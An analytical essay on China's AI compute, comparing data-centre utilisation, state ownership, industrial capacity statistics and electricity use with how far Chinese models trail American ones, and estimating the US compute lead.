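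Defenders of early building can point to industries where China built far more than it needed and came to lead the world. Barwick and colleagues' slides from November 2019 show Chinese output of cars, car parts, steel and solar panels growing 20- to 30-fold in about 15 years, and credit industrial policy with part of that growth. Their article *Industrial Policy* includes solar panels among the industries that Chinese firms quickly came to dominate. *Chine. Des centres de données vides* (Ferrario, 2026) notes that overcapacity in solar panels was still a subject of trade disputes in 2026. A country can therefore lead an industry despite excess capacity, and the excess may even have helped by pushing down prices.

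Solar panels are a poor guide to AI chips. People cite them because they succeeded, but a fair test would include the programmes that failed. Barwick and colleagues' *Industrial Policy: Lessons from Shipbuilding* describes mixed success for the national shipbuilding programmes of Europe, Japan, South Korea and China, especially once their costs are counted. The solar comparison also relies on China's lead in making panels, which is different from owning them, so the equivalent in AI would be too many chip factories. Surplus factories could lower chip prices for years, whereas surplus chips in a county data centre soon become obsolete.

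### How chips differ from factories

Idle time wastes a larger share of a chip's lifetime value than of a shipyard's. Suppose a chip lasts five years and the value of its work halves every two years. If it sits idle for its first year, it loses 36 percent of its lifetime value. A shipyard whose work is worth the same amount each year for 30 years loses about 3 percent. For the same amount of idle time, overinvestment in chips is therefore much more wasteful than most of the overinvestment economists have studied.

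On the other hand, a chip's owner can rent it to someone else over a network, so a bad purchase needn't stay idle. In the studies of factories, the firm that owns the capital usually also uses it, but a data centre's owner may not fill it with its own chips. According to Everlyn and colleagues, the state telephone companies own about a third of China's data-centre capacity, down from a majority in the 2010s. ByteDance, the largest tenant in the country, rents nearly all the space it occupies, so a state-owned building may be full of a private company's chips.

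One of these telephone companies seems to have too little AI capacity. Ferrario reports that China Mobile more than doubled its revenue from AI computing services in the first half of 2026 and signed contracts for capacity it had not yet built. But three centres in one central province had a combined design capacity six times the expected local demand. This contrast fits the finding that government intervention distorts investment mainly in local state firms.

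Companies outside the industry have also made bad investments. Lotus Holdings, China's largest maker of the flavour enhancer MSG, started renting out AI computing in 2025. It reported chip utilisation of nearly 90 percent and ordered several thousand more chips in December. Several customers then cancelled their contracts, and in July 2026 the new chips were still in their packaging. Richardson's method might not have classified the order as overinvestment, because the company's growth prospects looked excellent at the time.

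Lotus got into trouble because operators expect to recover the cost of their equipment over eight years on average, while customers usually rent for one. This mismatch affects any owner. Ferrario cites industry estimates that Chinese centres use 20 to 30 percent of their capacity and need to use at least 40 percent to cover their costs. Ferrario blames banks that lend according to political priorities, which is plausible for local governments but doesn't explain why Lotus's customers left.

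A data centre that loses money can still deliver plenty of computing. Once an operator has bought the chips, it is better off running them for any rent that exceeds the cost of power and staff, even if it never recovers the purchase price. Such a centre is a bad investment, but its chips belong in a forecast of national capability. Conversely, some profitable companies keep chips idle in case they need them later.

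The limited supply of advanced chips makes misallocation more harmful. A subsidized shipyard could buy more steel without taking much from its competitors. But if China can make or import only a certain number of advanced chips a year, each chip sent to an unused county data centre is unavailable to Alibaba or DeepSeek. This reduces the amount of computing done without changing the national chip count.

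### Putting a bound on the effect

A simple calculation shows how much state ownership could lower the national average. Suppose that the state share of the chips is one third, the same as the telephone companies' share of data-centre capacity. State chips are busy 30 percent of the time and private ones 70 percent:

(1/3 × 30%) + (2/3 × 70%) ≈ 57%

That is about a fifth below the 70 percent that an all-private fleet would reach. More generally:

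share of work lost = state share × (1 − state rate ÷ private rate)

With a one-third share of the chips, state firms can't halve average national utilization. Even if all their chips sat idle, the average would fall by only a third, from 70 to 47 percent. To halve it, state firms would have to own half the chips and use none of them, or own seven-eighths and use them 30 percent of the time.

The state share of AI chips is the most uncertain input. In the 2024 spending estimates in ChinaTalk, an alternative source for this share, telephone companies, local governments and other state firms account for 46 percent of the total. That figure overstates the state's share because the estimates omit ByteDance and Huawei. Local governments and the other state firms alone account for 11 percent. The last row of the table keeps the one-third share but assumes the gap in use is as large as the gap in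 returns between the wholly state-owned and private firms in Dollar and Wei's survey.

| Case | State share | State chips busy | Private chips busy | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone companies' share of data-centre capacity | 33% | 30% | 70% | 19% |
| All state spending in the 2024 estimates | 46% | 30% | 70% | 26% |
| The same spending without telephone companies | 11% | 30% | 70% | 6% |
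| One-third share, with the gap in returns | 33% | 41% | 70% | 14% |

China Mobile's growth suggests that the telephone companies keep their chips about as busy as private firms do, which would make the low end more plausible. The calculation may also overstate the loss because it assumes that private companies would use extra chips as heavily as the ones they already have, when they would probably put some of the extra chips to less urgent work. If work also runs more slowly on state-owned chips, the loss would be larger, but it couldn't exceed the state's share of the fleet.

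State ownership is also unlikely to explain the 36.8 percent utilization that CAICT reported for 2025, if that figure applied to the whole country. Assuming again that state chips run at 30 percent and private chips at 70 percent, the state would have to own 83 percent of the chips to bring the average down that far. Unless private utilization is well below 70 percent, this is another sign that the figure covers only some centres.

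A loss of a fifth of China's usable compute would raise the American lead from about sevenfold to between eight- and ninefold, if American chips were used as heavily as China's private ones. If compute keeps doubling every nine months, China would make up the loss in less than three months.

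## Lessons from industrial capacity statistics

Those calculations had to assume utilization rates for state and private AI chips, because no government publishes them. China and the United States do publish utilization rates for factories. Their statisticians have spent decades on problems that also affect chip counts, such as whether to count broken machines as capacity and how to combine old and new machines in one total.

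### What counts as a factory's capacity

Capacity utilization is actual output divided by the output that existing facilities could sustain. *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026) defines a company's capacity as the output it can maintain for a long time with its equipment running normally and enough labour, materials, fuel and transport. The bureau measures both output and capacity by value. Its quarterly survey covers about 110,000 industrial companies, including all large and medium-sized ones and a sample of small ones.

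Two agencies produce the American capacity utilization rate. The U.S. Census Bureau asks plants for the market value of what they made in the quarter and what they could have made at full capability. Its *Instructions for the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2022) tell managers to count only machinery that is in place and ready to run, to allow for normal downtime and repairs, and to assume a realistic work schedule. A plant that was idle all quarter still reports its capacity, along with an output of zero.

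The Federal Reserve uses these answers for industries with about 64 percent of American industrial capacity. For another 26 percent, it uses figures in physical units, such as tons of paper, according to its *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026). For the last 10 percent, it infers capacity from past peaks in production.

The Census Bureau also asks what each plant could produce in a national emergency. For this estimate, managers assume that machines run as close to 168 hours a week as possible, and they include equipment that would first need major repairs. Suppose a plant makes $1.2 million of goods in a quarter and could sustain $1.5 million in normal conditions or $2.4 million in an emergency. It is using 80 percent of its normal capacity and 50 percent of its emergency capacity.

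| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | About 110,000 companies | A sample of about 7,500 plants, plus government and trade data |
| Sectors | Mining, manufacturing, electricity, heat, gas and water | Mining, manufacturing, electricity and gas, plus logging and some publishing |
| Timing | Quarterly, without seasonal adjustment | Monthly, with seasonal adjustment |
| Latest rate, all industry | 73.1% (third quarter of 2026) | 76.8% (October 2026) |
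| Latest rate, manufacturing | 73.3% | 77.1% |

The Chinese values come from 每经网's *2026年三季度全国规模以上工业产能利用率为73.1%* (2026), a reprint of the bureau's release. The 73.1 percent rate is the second-lowest since the second quarter of 2020, according to 财新网's *三季度工业产能利用率微升至73.1% 汽车制造业创10个季度以来最低* (2026). The American rate is also below its long-run average of 79.4 percent.

The 3.7-point difference between the two countries may come partly from differences in method. The Fed adjusts its rates to keep them consistent with a discontinued survey of large companies, which makes them higher than the Census Bureau's. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Methodology* reports that only 40 to 45 percent of plants typically respond to the voluntary survey.

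Even these long-established figures change after publication. EconoTimes' *U.S. Industrial Production Falls 0.4% Despite Factory Gains* (2026) reported the Fed's first estimate of October capacity utilization as 76.4 percent. A week later, the Fed's annual revision raised it to 76.8 percent. The revision also raised the rate for the end of 2025 by 0.9 percentage points, partly because the Fed now thinks capacity grew more slowly than it had estimated. The published utilization rate can therefore rise without any increase in production.

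Neither country's rate covers computing services. China's includes factories that assemble AI servers and power stations that supply data centres, but not the data centres themselves. Chinese makers of computers, communication equipment and other electronics ran at 80.2 percent of capacity in the third quarter, well above the car industry's 66.2 percent. That is good evidence that the factories were busy, but it doesn't show whether anyone was using the servers they made.

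Data centres would look much busier under the factory definition. Take the hypothetical centre with 5,000 installed chips, of which 4,500 are switched on and 2,700 are running a job. It does 16 percent of the work that its installed chips could do at their rated speed. A factory statistician would leave out the other 500 chips if they needed major repairs, and wouldn't measure the rest against a speed that no real job reaches. If the manager thought the centre could keep 85 percent of its working chips busy at their usual speed, the rate would be:

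2,700 ÷ (4,500 × 85%) ≈ 71%

A factory utilization rate of 73 percent is close to the average for Chinese industry. Anyone comparing it with a chip utilization rate of 20 or 30 percent should first check what full capacity means in each case.

### From a stock of machines to a flow of services

Economists add up machines of different kinds and ages by estimating capital services, the flow of work that a stock of equipment can provide over a period. A utilization rate doesn't show how to do this. The OECD manual *Measuring Capital* (2009) is the standard guide to estimating capital services.

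Statisticians start with everything firms have bought, valued at constant prices, and subtract the assets that have probably gone out of service. They adjust the remainder down for lost efficiency, because older machines may run more slowly or break down more often. They then weight each type of machine by its rental price, on the reasoning that a firm won't pay twice as much to rent one machine as another unless it expects about twice the value from it.

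Most firms own their machines, so the statistician usually has to calculate the rent:

yearly rental price = purchase price × (rate of return + share of value lost in the year)

If a chip costs $30,000, loses 35 percent of its value in a year and must earn an 8 percent return, the rent is $12,900 a year, or about $1.50 an hour, before electricity and other running costs.

An asset can lose value without losing efficiency. A chip's resale price may halve when a better model comes out, even though the chip does as much arithmetic as before. Forecasters who use depreciation in company accounts to estimate how much of a country's chip stock remains would therefore usually underestimate it.

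The table applies the method to an invented fleet of three Nvidia generations. It assumes that 80 percent of the A100s, 90 percent of the H100s and all the new B200s are still in service, and that the surviving A100s have lost 10 percent of their efficiency and the surviving H100s 5 percent. These percentages and the rents are round numbers.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
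| Chips bought | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Still in service | 2,400 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 5,200 |
| After loss of efficiency | 2,160 | 1,710 | 1,000 | 4,870 |
| Rent relative to an H100 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | |
| Capital services, in H100s | 864 | 1,710 | 2,000 | 4,574 |

The 6,000 chips count as about 5,460 H100e by rated speed, and the capital-services figure is 16 percent lower than that. Retirement and ageing account for nearly two-thirds of the difference, and the rents account for the rest.

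The choice between counting chips and measuring capital services makes a bigger difference to estimates of growth. If the owner buys another 1,000 chips, the number in service rises by 19 percent whichever model they are. Capital services rise by 44 percent if the new chips are B200s, but by only 9 percent if they are A100s in perfect condition.

Chip rents also reflect memory, software and the connections between chips, which rated speed does not measure. The market rent of an H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, would show how much customers value each. But in China, export controls make Nvidia chips scarce, while vouchers and electricity discounts lower the cost of using other chips. Chinese rents are therefore a less reliable guide to how much work each chip can do.

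### How running hours entered growth accounting

The standard method still assumes that a machine in service provides its usual services, even if the factory has gone from three shifts to one. This caused trouble in growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth between its inputs and its productivity:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

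Suppose output grew by 5 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, and capital's share of income was a third. Productivity then seems to have grown by 3.3 percent. But if the machines also ran 6 percent longer, capital services grew by about 9 percent, and productivity grew by only 1.3 percent.

A forecaster who divides AI progress between chips and better algorithms can make the same mistake. A company that goes from using its chips half the time to using them almost all the time nearly doubles its compute without buying more chips. If its models then improve, someone who looks only at its chip count will attribute the improvement to better algorithms.

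In 1963, Murray Foss, an economist at the US Commerce Department, produced some of the first good evidence on how many hours equipment runs. He compared the electricity that factory motors used with what they would have used running nonstop. He concluded that American equipment ran a third to a half more hours a year in the mid-1950s than in the 1920s. Estimates that left out this increase had counted the extra output as productivity.

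*The Explanation of Productivity Change* (Jorgenson and Griliches, 1967) used Foss's evidence for one of several corrections to estimates of American growth from 1945 to 1965. Together, the corrections raised the share of output growth explained by growth in inputs from 52 percent to 97 percent. The utilization correction alone cut estimated productivity growth from about 1.4 percent a year to just under 1 percent. Most of the other changes came from weighting different kinds of capital and labour by what they earned.

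Edward Denison objected in 1969 that Jorgenson and Griliches had taken evidence on the running hours of electric motors in manufacturing and applied it to many other kinds of capital. In their reply, they scaled back their adjustment for running hours, and productivity again explained a substantial part of growth. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose journal devoted a special issue to the dispute in 1972, attributes it to major differences in concepts and methods (BEA, 2021). Griliches reviewed the criticism in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity* (1988) and still sympathized with the main argument of the 1967 paper he wrote with Jorgenson.

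Denison rightly objected that factory motors could not represent all American capital. The same objection applies to China's AI chips. CAICT's finding that customers used 36.8 percent of card-hours probably covers only some centres, so it can't represent the whole country.

In 1995 Craig Burnside, Martin Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo used similar evidence to study booms and recessions, taking electricity consumption as a proxy for capital services. Output had seemed to rise at least in proportion to hours worked during booms, as if factories became more efficient when they were busy. The electricity data suggested that firms were running their machines more. With that correction, swings in measured productivity looked much less like the cause of the business cycle.

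In 2006, Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball used hours per worker to estimate how intensively firms used their machines, assuming that a firm that works its staff harder also works its machines harder. After also correcting for returns to scale and imperfect competition, they found that when technology improves, firms at first use less labour and invest less, while output hardly changes. This reversed a common conclusion drawn from uncorrected productivity, which tends to rise along with employment.

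### Chinese wind power

Wind power is the best-measured example of a country's installed capacity producing much less than its size suggested. Xi Lu, Michael McElroy and colleagues compared wind power in China and the United States in *Nature Energy* in 2016. The last row shows the capacity factors implied by their totals.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Installed wind capacity | 145.1 GW | 75.0 GW |
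| Electricity generated in a year | 186.3 billion kWh | 190.9 billion kWh |
| Capacity factor | 15% | 29% |

China had almost twice the wind capacity of the United States but generated slightly less electricity from it. Part of the gap in output per unit of capacity arises because the calculation divides a full year's generation by year-end capacity, and China had just added many turbines. China's energy regulator reported the equivalent of 1,728 hours at full power for 2015, or about 20 percent of the year, which is still far below the American figure.

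The same problem is worse for AI chips. If a country's stock doubles every nine months, its average stock over a year is only 65 percent of its year-end stock. Dividing the year's work by the year-end stock would make the chips look a third less productive than they were.

Lu and colleagues estimated that weaker wind in China accounted for a small part of the difference in 2012. Lower turbine quality, delays in connecting finished wind farms to the grid, and curtailment (grid operators turning away electricity that turbines could have supplied) each contributed nearly three times as much. Many wind farms were in the north and west, far from the big cities and short of transmission lines, and local grids often gave coal plants priority.

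AI chips can suffer similar losses. Chips waiting for installation are like unconnected turbines, chips without customers are like curtailed turbines, and a low MFU has much the same effect as poor turbine quality. The wind figures show that such losses can roughly halve what a country gets from its equipment, but they don't show that Chinese chips have lost as much.

Much of the waste in wind power was temporary. China curtailed about 15 percent of its potential wind generation in 2015 and 17 percent in 2016. The rate fell to 7 percent by 2018 and about 3 percent by 2020, and was around 4 percent in 2024. The government built long-distance power lines, stopped approving new wind farms in the worst provinces and made coal plants more flexible. The Strategist writes that curtailment of renewable energy in western China still exceeds 30 percent, but a rate that high could describe only the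 worst places. A forecaster who assumed the 2016 losses were permanent would have been badly wrong by 2020, and a forecast that applies a fixed discount for idle Chinese chips could be wrong for the same reason.

### Checking chip use against electricity

Foss's approach suggests a simple check on China's data centres. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) gives an official figure of 170 billion kilowatt-hours for the country's computing centres in 2025, less than 2 percent of national electricity use. Spread over the year, that is an average load of about 19 GW:

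170 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 19.4 million kW, or 19.4 GW

Everlyn and colleagues track more than 24 GW of Chinese data-centre capacity, so the centres seem to run at about 81 percent of capacity. This is further evidence against the claim that four-fifths of China's data-centre capacity is idle. It is much weaker evidence about AI chips, because the result varies greatly depending on which reasonable assumptions are used.

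| Calculation | Load as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| 19.4 GW of load, 24 GW of capacity | 81% |
| After removing cooling and other overheads, if they add 40% to the computing load | 58% |
| The same, if capacity was a fifth lower in mid-2025 | 72% |
| The same load without overheads, with the International Energy Agency's 31.9 GW | 43% |

The second row matters because capacity figures often cover only the power available to computing equipment, while the electricity total probably includes cooling. The third row allows for growth between 2025, the year of the electricity figure, and September 2026, when SemiAnalysis published its capacity figure.

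The two sources probably also cover different sites. China's energy regulator expects computing to use 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, an average load of about 91 GW. The existing, scheduled and announced capacity that SemiAnalysis tracks totals only about 74 GW. Either the regulator counts many sites that SemiAnalysis doesn't track, or it expects a lot of construction that nobody has announced.

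Most of the uncertainty about AI chips would remain even if the sources matched, because ordinary servers use much of the electricity. If China had 3 million AI chips and each needed 1.5 kW at full load, as at Huawei's Horinger campus, they would draw 4.5 GW in total. The 1.5 kW figure is generous, since many of the chips are smaller.

Idle chips use electricity too. A chip may hold a model in memory while it waits for a request, and the rest of the server stays on. If an idle chip and its share of the server draw 30 percent of their full power, the load at two levels of use would be:

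70 percent busy: 4.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 3.6 GW

30 percent busy: 4.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 2.3 GW

With cooling included, the difference is about 1.8 GW, or 9 percent of the national load. The share of chips doing any work could therefore fall by more than half, and electricity demand would change by less than the differences between the figures in the table. Electricity use of 170 billion kilowatt-hours is therefore compatible with low chip use.

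The electricity a busy chip uses doesn't show how much useful work it does, because chips also draw power while they repeat work lost in a crash or wait for data from other chips. Electricity use was a better proxy in the work of Burnside and his co-authors because they followed changes over time in industries whose machines changed slowly. AI operators replace their chips every few years with more efficient ones, so a data centre's electricity use can stay flat while its output grows.

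Electricity readings from a single building with known chips would be more useful than a national total. Grid operators can currently read a data centre's meter but can't see what its computers are doing. Wang Zesen of a State Grid research institute says there is still no settled way to share that information.

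## How well chip stocks predict AI capability

Even an exact measure of the work a country's chips do would not show what the country gains from it. "National AI capability" can mean the quality of a country's best model, the amount of AI work it can run, the number of good models its developers produce, or the speed of its research. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told TIME that the best metrics are "the numbers we don't have" and that people disagree about whether the goal is to use AI across the economy, build robots or create human-like intelligence.

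A country's best model depends on how many chips one developer can gather for a single training run and the experiments before it, and the rest of the country's stock hardly matters. The number of good models depends on how many developers have enough chips. Caixin Global (2026), summarizing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports 50 models for the United States and 30 for China. That ratio of 1.7 is far below any estimate of the compute gap between the two countries.

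The volume of AI work grows almost in proportion to the usable stock of chips, but the speed of research grows less. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the chips would double the speed of research.

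### The compute gap

Recent estimates of the American advantage in compute mostly fall between six and nine to one. Epoch's ownership figures imply about seven to one, and Dan Wang gives the same number in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, puts it at six or seven to one. That same month, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated about eight to one between the two countries and ten to one between their top five labs. Parrack uses nine to one.

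The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Rhodium Group compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, a broader count than chips on Chinese soil. In its scenarios for 2030, the ratio ranges from 3:1 to 17:1, depending on American policy and on how many chips China can make.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation made one of the more careful measurements in April 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) used a method based on item response theory, which comes from school testing and estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together:

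chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In the formula CAISI used, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, DeepSeek V4 looked level with American models only two months old. The two sets of tests differ most on questions that developers couldn't have seen. V4 scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests, about as well as OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. But it scored 44 percent on a private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78, and 46 percent on a non-public set of abstract puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 79. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it committed to its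 list of tests in advance.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described as resetting the race overnight. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), found a lag of less than two months on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short programming tasks. The lag was about five months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark.

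| Measurement | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, its own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, tests chosen by DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, Epoch index, nearest American models | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Epoch index, trend lines | Kimi K3 | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best at each date | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

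The last row comes from Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries. According to CFR, the think tank where McGuire works, DeepSeek's technical paper gives another figure for V4, three to six months.

These lags are all backward-looking, measuring how long ago American models reached China's current level. Forecasters may care more about how long China will take to reach today's American level. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 announcement, twice the backward-looking lag. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, so comparisons of public releases understate the American lead.

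Score gaps are harder to interpret than dates. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, the kind most Chinese labs release, trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its index. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Epoch also describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart.

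The AI Index's widely repeated finding that the gap has shrunk to 2.7 percent is even less informative. It is based on scores from Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. In March 2026, the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese score, but Arena's scale has no meaningful zero, so the percentage means nothing. A 39-point lead implies that users prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

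The gap also changes with release dates. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in late October. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that it would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By early December, it was 11 or 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New American releases could have caused the change, or Artificial Analysis may have revised its index.

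### From a compute gap to months

If training compute determined model quality, a country with an eighth of the compute would be where the leader was when the leader had an eighth of its present compute. The time this takes depends on how fast frontier training runs grow:

months behind = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth)

With fivefold growth a year and a ratio of eight:

12 × log(8) ÷ log(5) ≈ 15.5 months

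McGuire's growth rate of 4.2-fold gives a lag of 17 months. Both estimates are about twice the average observed lag. At fivefold growth, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of only 2.6.

Better algorithms shorten the lead that extra chips provide, because they let developers get more from the same chips. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Frontier models then improve as if training compute were growing 15-fold a year, and an eightfold gap in chips gives a lead of only 9.2 months.

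That lower figure applies only if Chinese developers have the newest algorithms. If their algorithms are as old as the American models they can match, their algorithms and models lag by the same number of months, and the figure goes back to 15.5.

| Compute ratio | 4.2-fold growth | Fivefold growth | 15-fold growth, with shared algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10.5 months | 9.3 months | 5.6 months |
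| 6 | 15.0 months | 13.4 months | 7.9 months |
| 8 | 17.4 months | 15.5 months | 9.2 months |
| 9 | 18.4 months | 16.4 months | 9.7 months |

The right-hand column comes close to CAISI's eight months, but this is weak support for the method. Plausible inputs to the formula can give anything from under 6 months to over 18, so a forecaster could almost always find inputs that fit a known figure afterward.

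Allowing for idle or inefficient chips in China makes the mismatch worse. If China got half as much work from each chip as the United States, an eightfold gap would become sixteenfold, and the predicted lag at fivefold annual growth would rise from 15.5 to nearly 21 months. Forecasts based on chip counts already underestimate the best Chinese models, so waste in county data centres can't explain the error, though it may matter a great deal for other kinds of capability.

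### Why the lag is shorter than the chips imply

One possible reason is that compute is more concentrated in China's leading labs. A national total includes chips in banks, universities and hundreds of companies that will never train a frontier model, so it is better to compare leading developers. Parrack estimates that a top American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, compared with a ninefold gap between the two countries. If both figures are right, the Chinese lab's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times the American lab's share. If compute grows fivefold a year, using the gap between labs instead of the gap between countries shortens the predicted lag by seven months.

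The concentration of compute within each country was central to the argument of the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent, but that Google, probably the largest American holder, had only about 15 percent of the world's total. It expected China to combine two-thirds of its compute in a national project from 2026, so that the leading American project would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China's. It forecast that China would lag by three to six months. If compute grows fivefold a year, leads of 1.5 and 2 times are equivalent to about three and five months.

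The forecast lag was close to the actual lag, but the reason given for it looks wrong. The best Chinese models of 2026 have come from different companies. ByteDance, the country's largest data-centre tenant, had the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena in March, but Moonshot, a start-up, made the models that narrowed the gap in July and October. The Institute for Progress's ten-to-one ratio between the top labs also contradicts Parrack's 3.5. Concentration probably explains some of the difference between prediction and observation, but the evidence for how much is poor.

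The quality of American companies' models also doesn't closely follow their chip stocks. scaling01 found in July that Google had fallen behind the Chinese frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, despite its enormous supply of chips. Google returned to contention in October with Gemini 4 Argon, according to 佘. Colossus 1 is another example, since xAI built it but Anthropic now rents it.

Followers have an easier task than leaders because they know that a result is possible and often roughly how to get it, while leaders use compute on ideas that fail. AI Futures Project argues that algorithmic secrets leak through published papers, conversations with the models and researchers who change jobs, and that this keeps all the large companies within about a year of one another. Chinese companies also contribute to the shared methods. 佘 reports that Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to original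 work such as a new optimizer and changes to the attention mechanism.

This is probably the best single explanation, because it accounts for why developers with very different chip stocks have stayed so close together. It also justifies the lower estimate of about nine months in the conversion. The explanation would be weaker if American labs stopped publishing and tightened their security, or if AI systems began to make important discoveries inside a lab faster than those discoveries leaked out. CFR suggests that the gap may already be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their research.

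Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed explanation. A developer can collect the stronger model's answers or use that model to grade a weaker model's attempts. Anthropic has said several times that it traced such activity to Chinese labs, and American security agencies have made similar accusations. scaling01 adds that Chinese labs' benchmark scores have risen faster than American labs' scores since about autumn 2025, but doesn't consider this good evidence. Developers can also raise scores by training specifically for well-known benchmarks.

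佘 treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, since it appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences. Chinese developers had gone more than two months without a major flagship before its release. The release shows that progress continued, but Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, and another model's answers are most useful in post-training. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell from the release date how much of the improvement came from distillation. K3's original architecture doesn't settle it either, because a company can design its own network and still train it partly on another model's answers.

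Cyber tests offer better, though indirect, evidence. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

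The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this uneven result. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against harmful requests, so anyone copying their answers would collect few examples of working attacks. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that Moonshot put less effort into hacking skills than into programming.

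Chinese developers also rent foreign chips, which ByteDance and Alibaba use for training. Counting these chips lowered the American advantage in the earlier estimate from eightfold to less than fivefold. At fivefold annual growth, reducing the advantage from eightfold to fivefold shortens the predicted lag from 15.5 to 12 months. Rhodium Group's ratio appears to include rented chips already. If it does, adjusting it for rental would count them twice.

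This supply is less secure than it was in the summer. According to Rhodium Group, the US Commerce Department issued a rule in late 2026 that closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. If the department enforces the rule, models trained a year from now will show how much the rentals mattered. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reports that ByteDance has pretrained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, so some models can be trained without foreign hardware.

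Finally, the measured lag may be too short. CAISI's and DeepSeek's tests give lags for the same model that differ by six months, nearly as much as the difference between the predicted lag of 15.5 months and the average observed lag. Most benchmarks also don't account for a model's size or the number of tokens it uses to reach an answer. scaling01 points out that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but reasons less efficiently than American models, so it can match their scores at a higher cost.

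### Chips and the volume of AI work

Chip stocks should predict how much AI work a country does much better than they predict the quality of its best model. A country that is behind can copy a training method, but it still needs chips every time somebody uses the resulting model. The available evidence supports this, although no public statistics compare the total AI work done in each country.

Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a ten-day tour of Chinese AI companies, concludes that compute shortages are holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, says limited access to compute and capital has helped push the Chinese industry toward more efficient models.

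Spending shows a similar gap. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with Microsoft's $80 billion in 2025 alone, which is about 4.5 times as much per year. But Moonshot, one of the companies Understanding AI visited, released a model two months after the visit that was only months behind the frontier. The chip shortage seems to limit how many customers and experiments Chinese companies can support more than it limits the quality of a single model.

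A country can have many AI users and still run little of the most demanding work, because someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day needs far less compute than a programmer who keeps several agents working for hours. Everlyn and colleagues report that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has 345 million monthly users, but that number doesn't show how much demanding work those users run.

Parrack calculates that with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China also put half its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, the remaining American compute would be 17 times China's:

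(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

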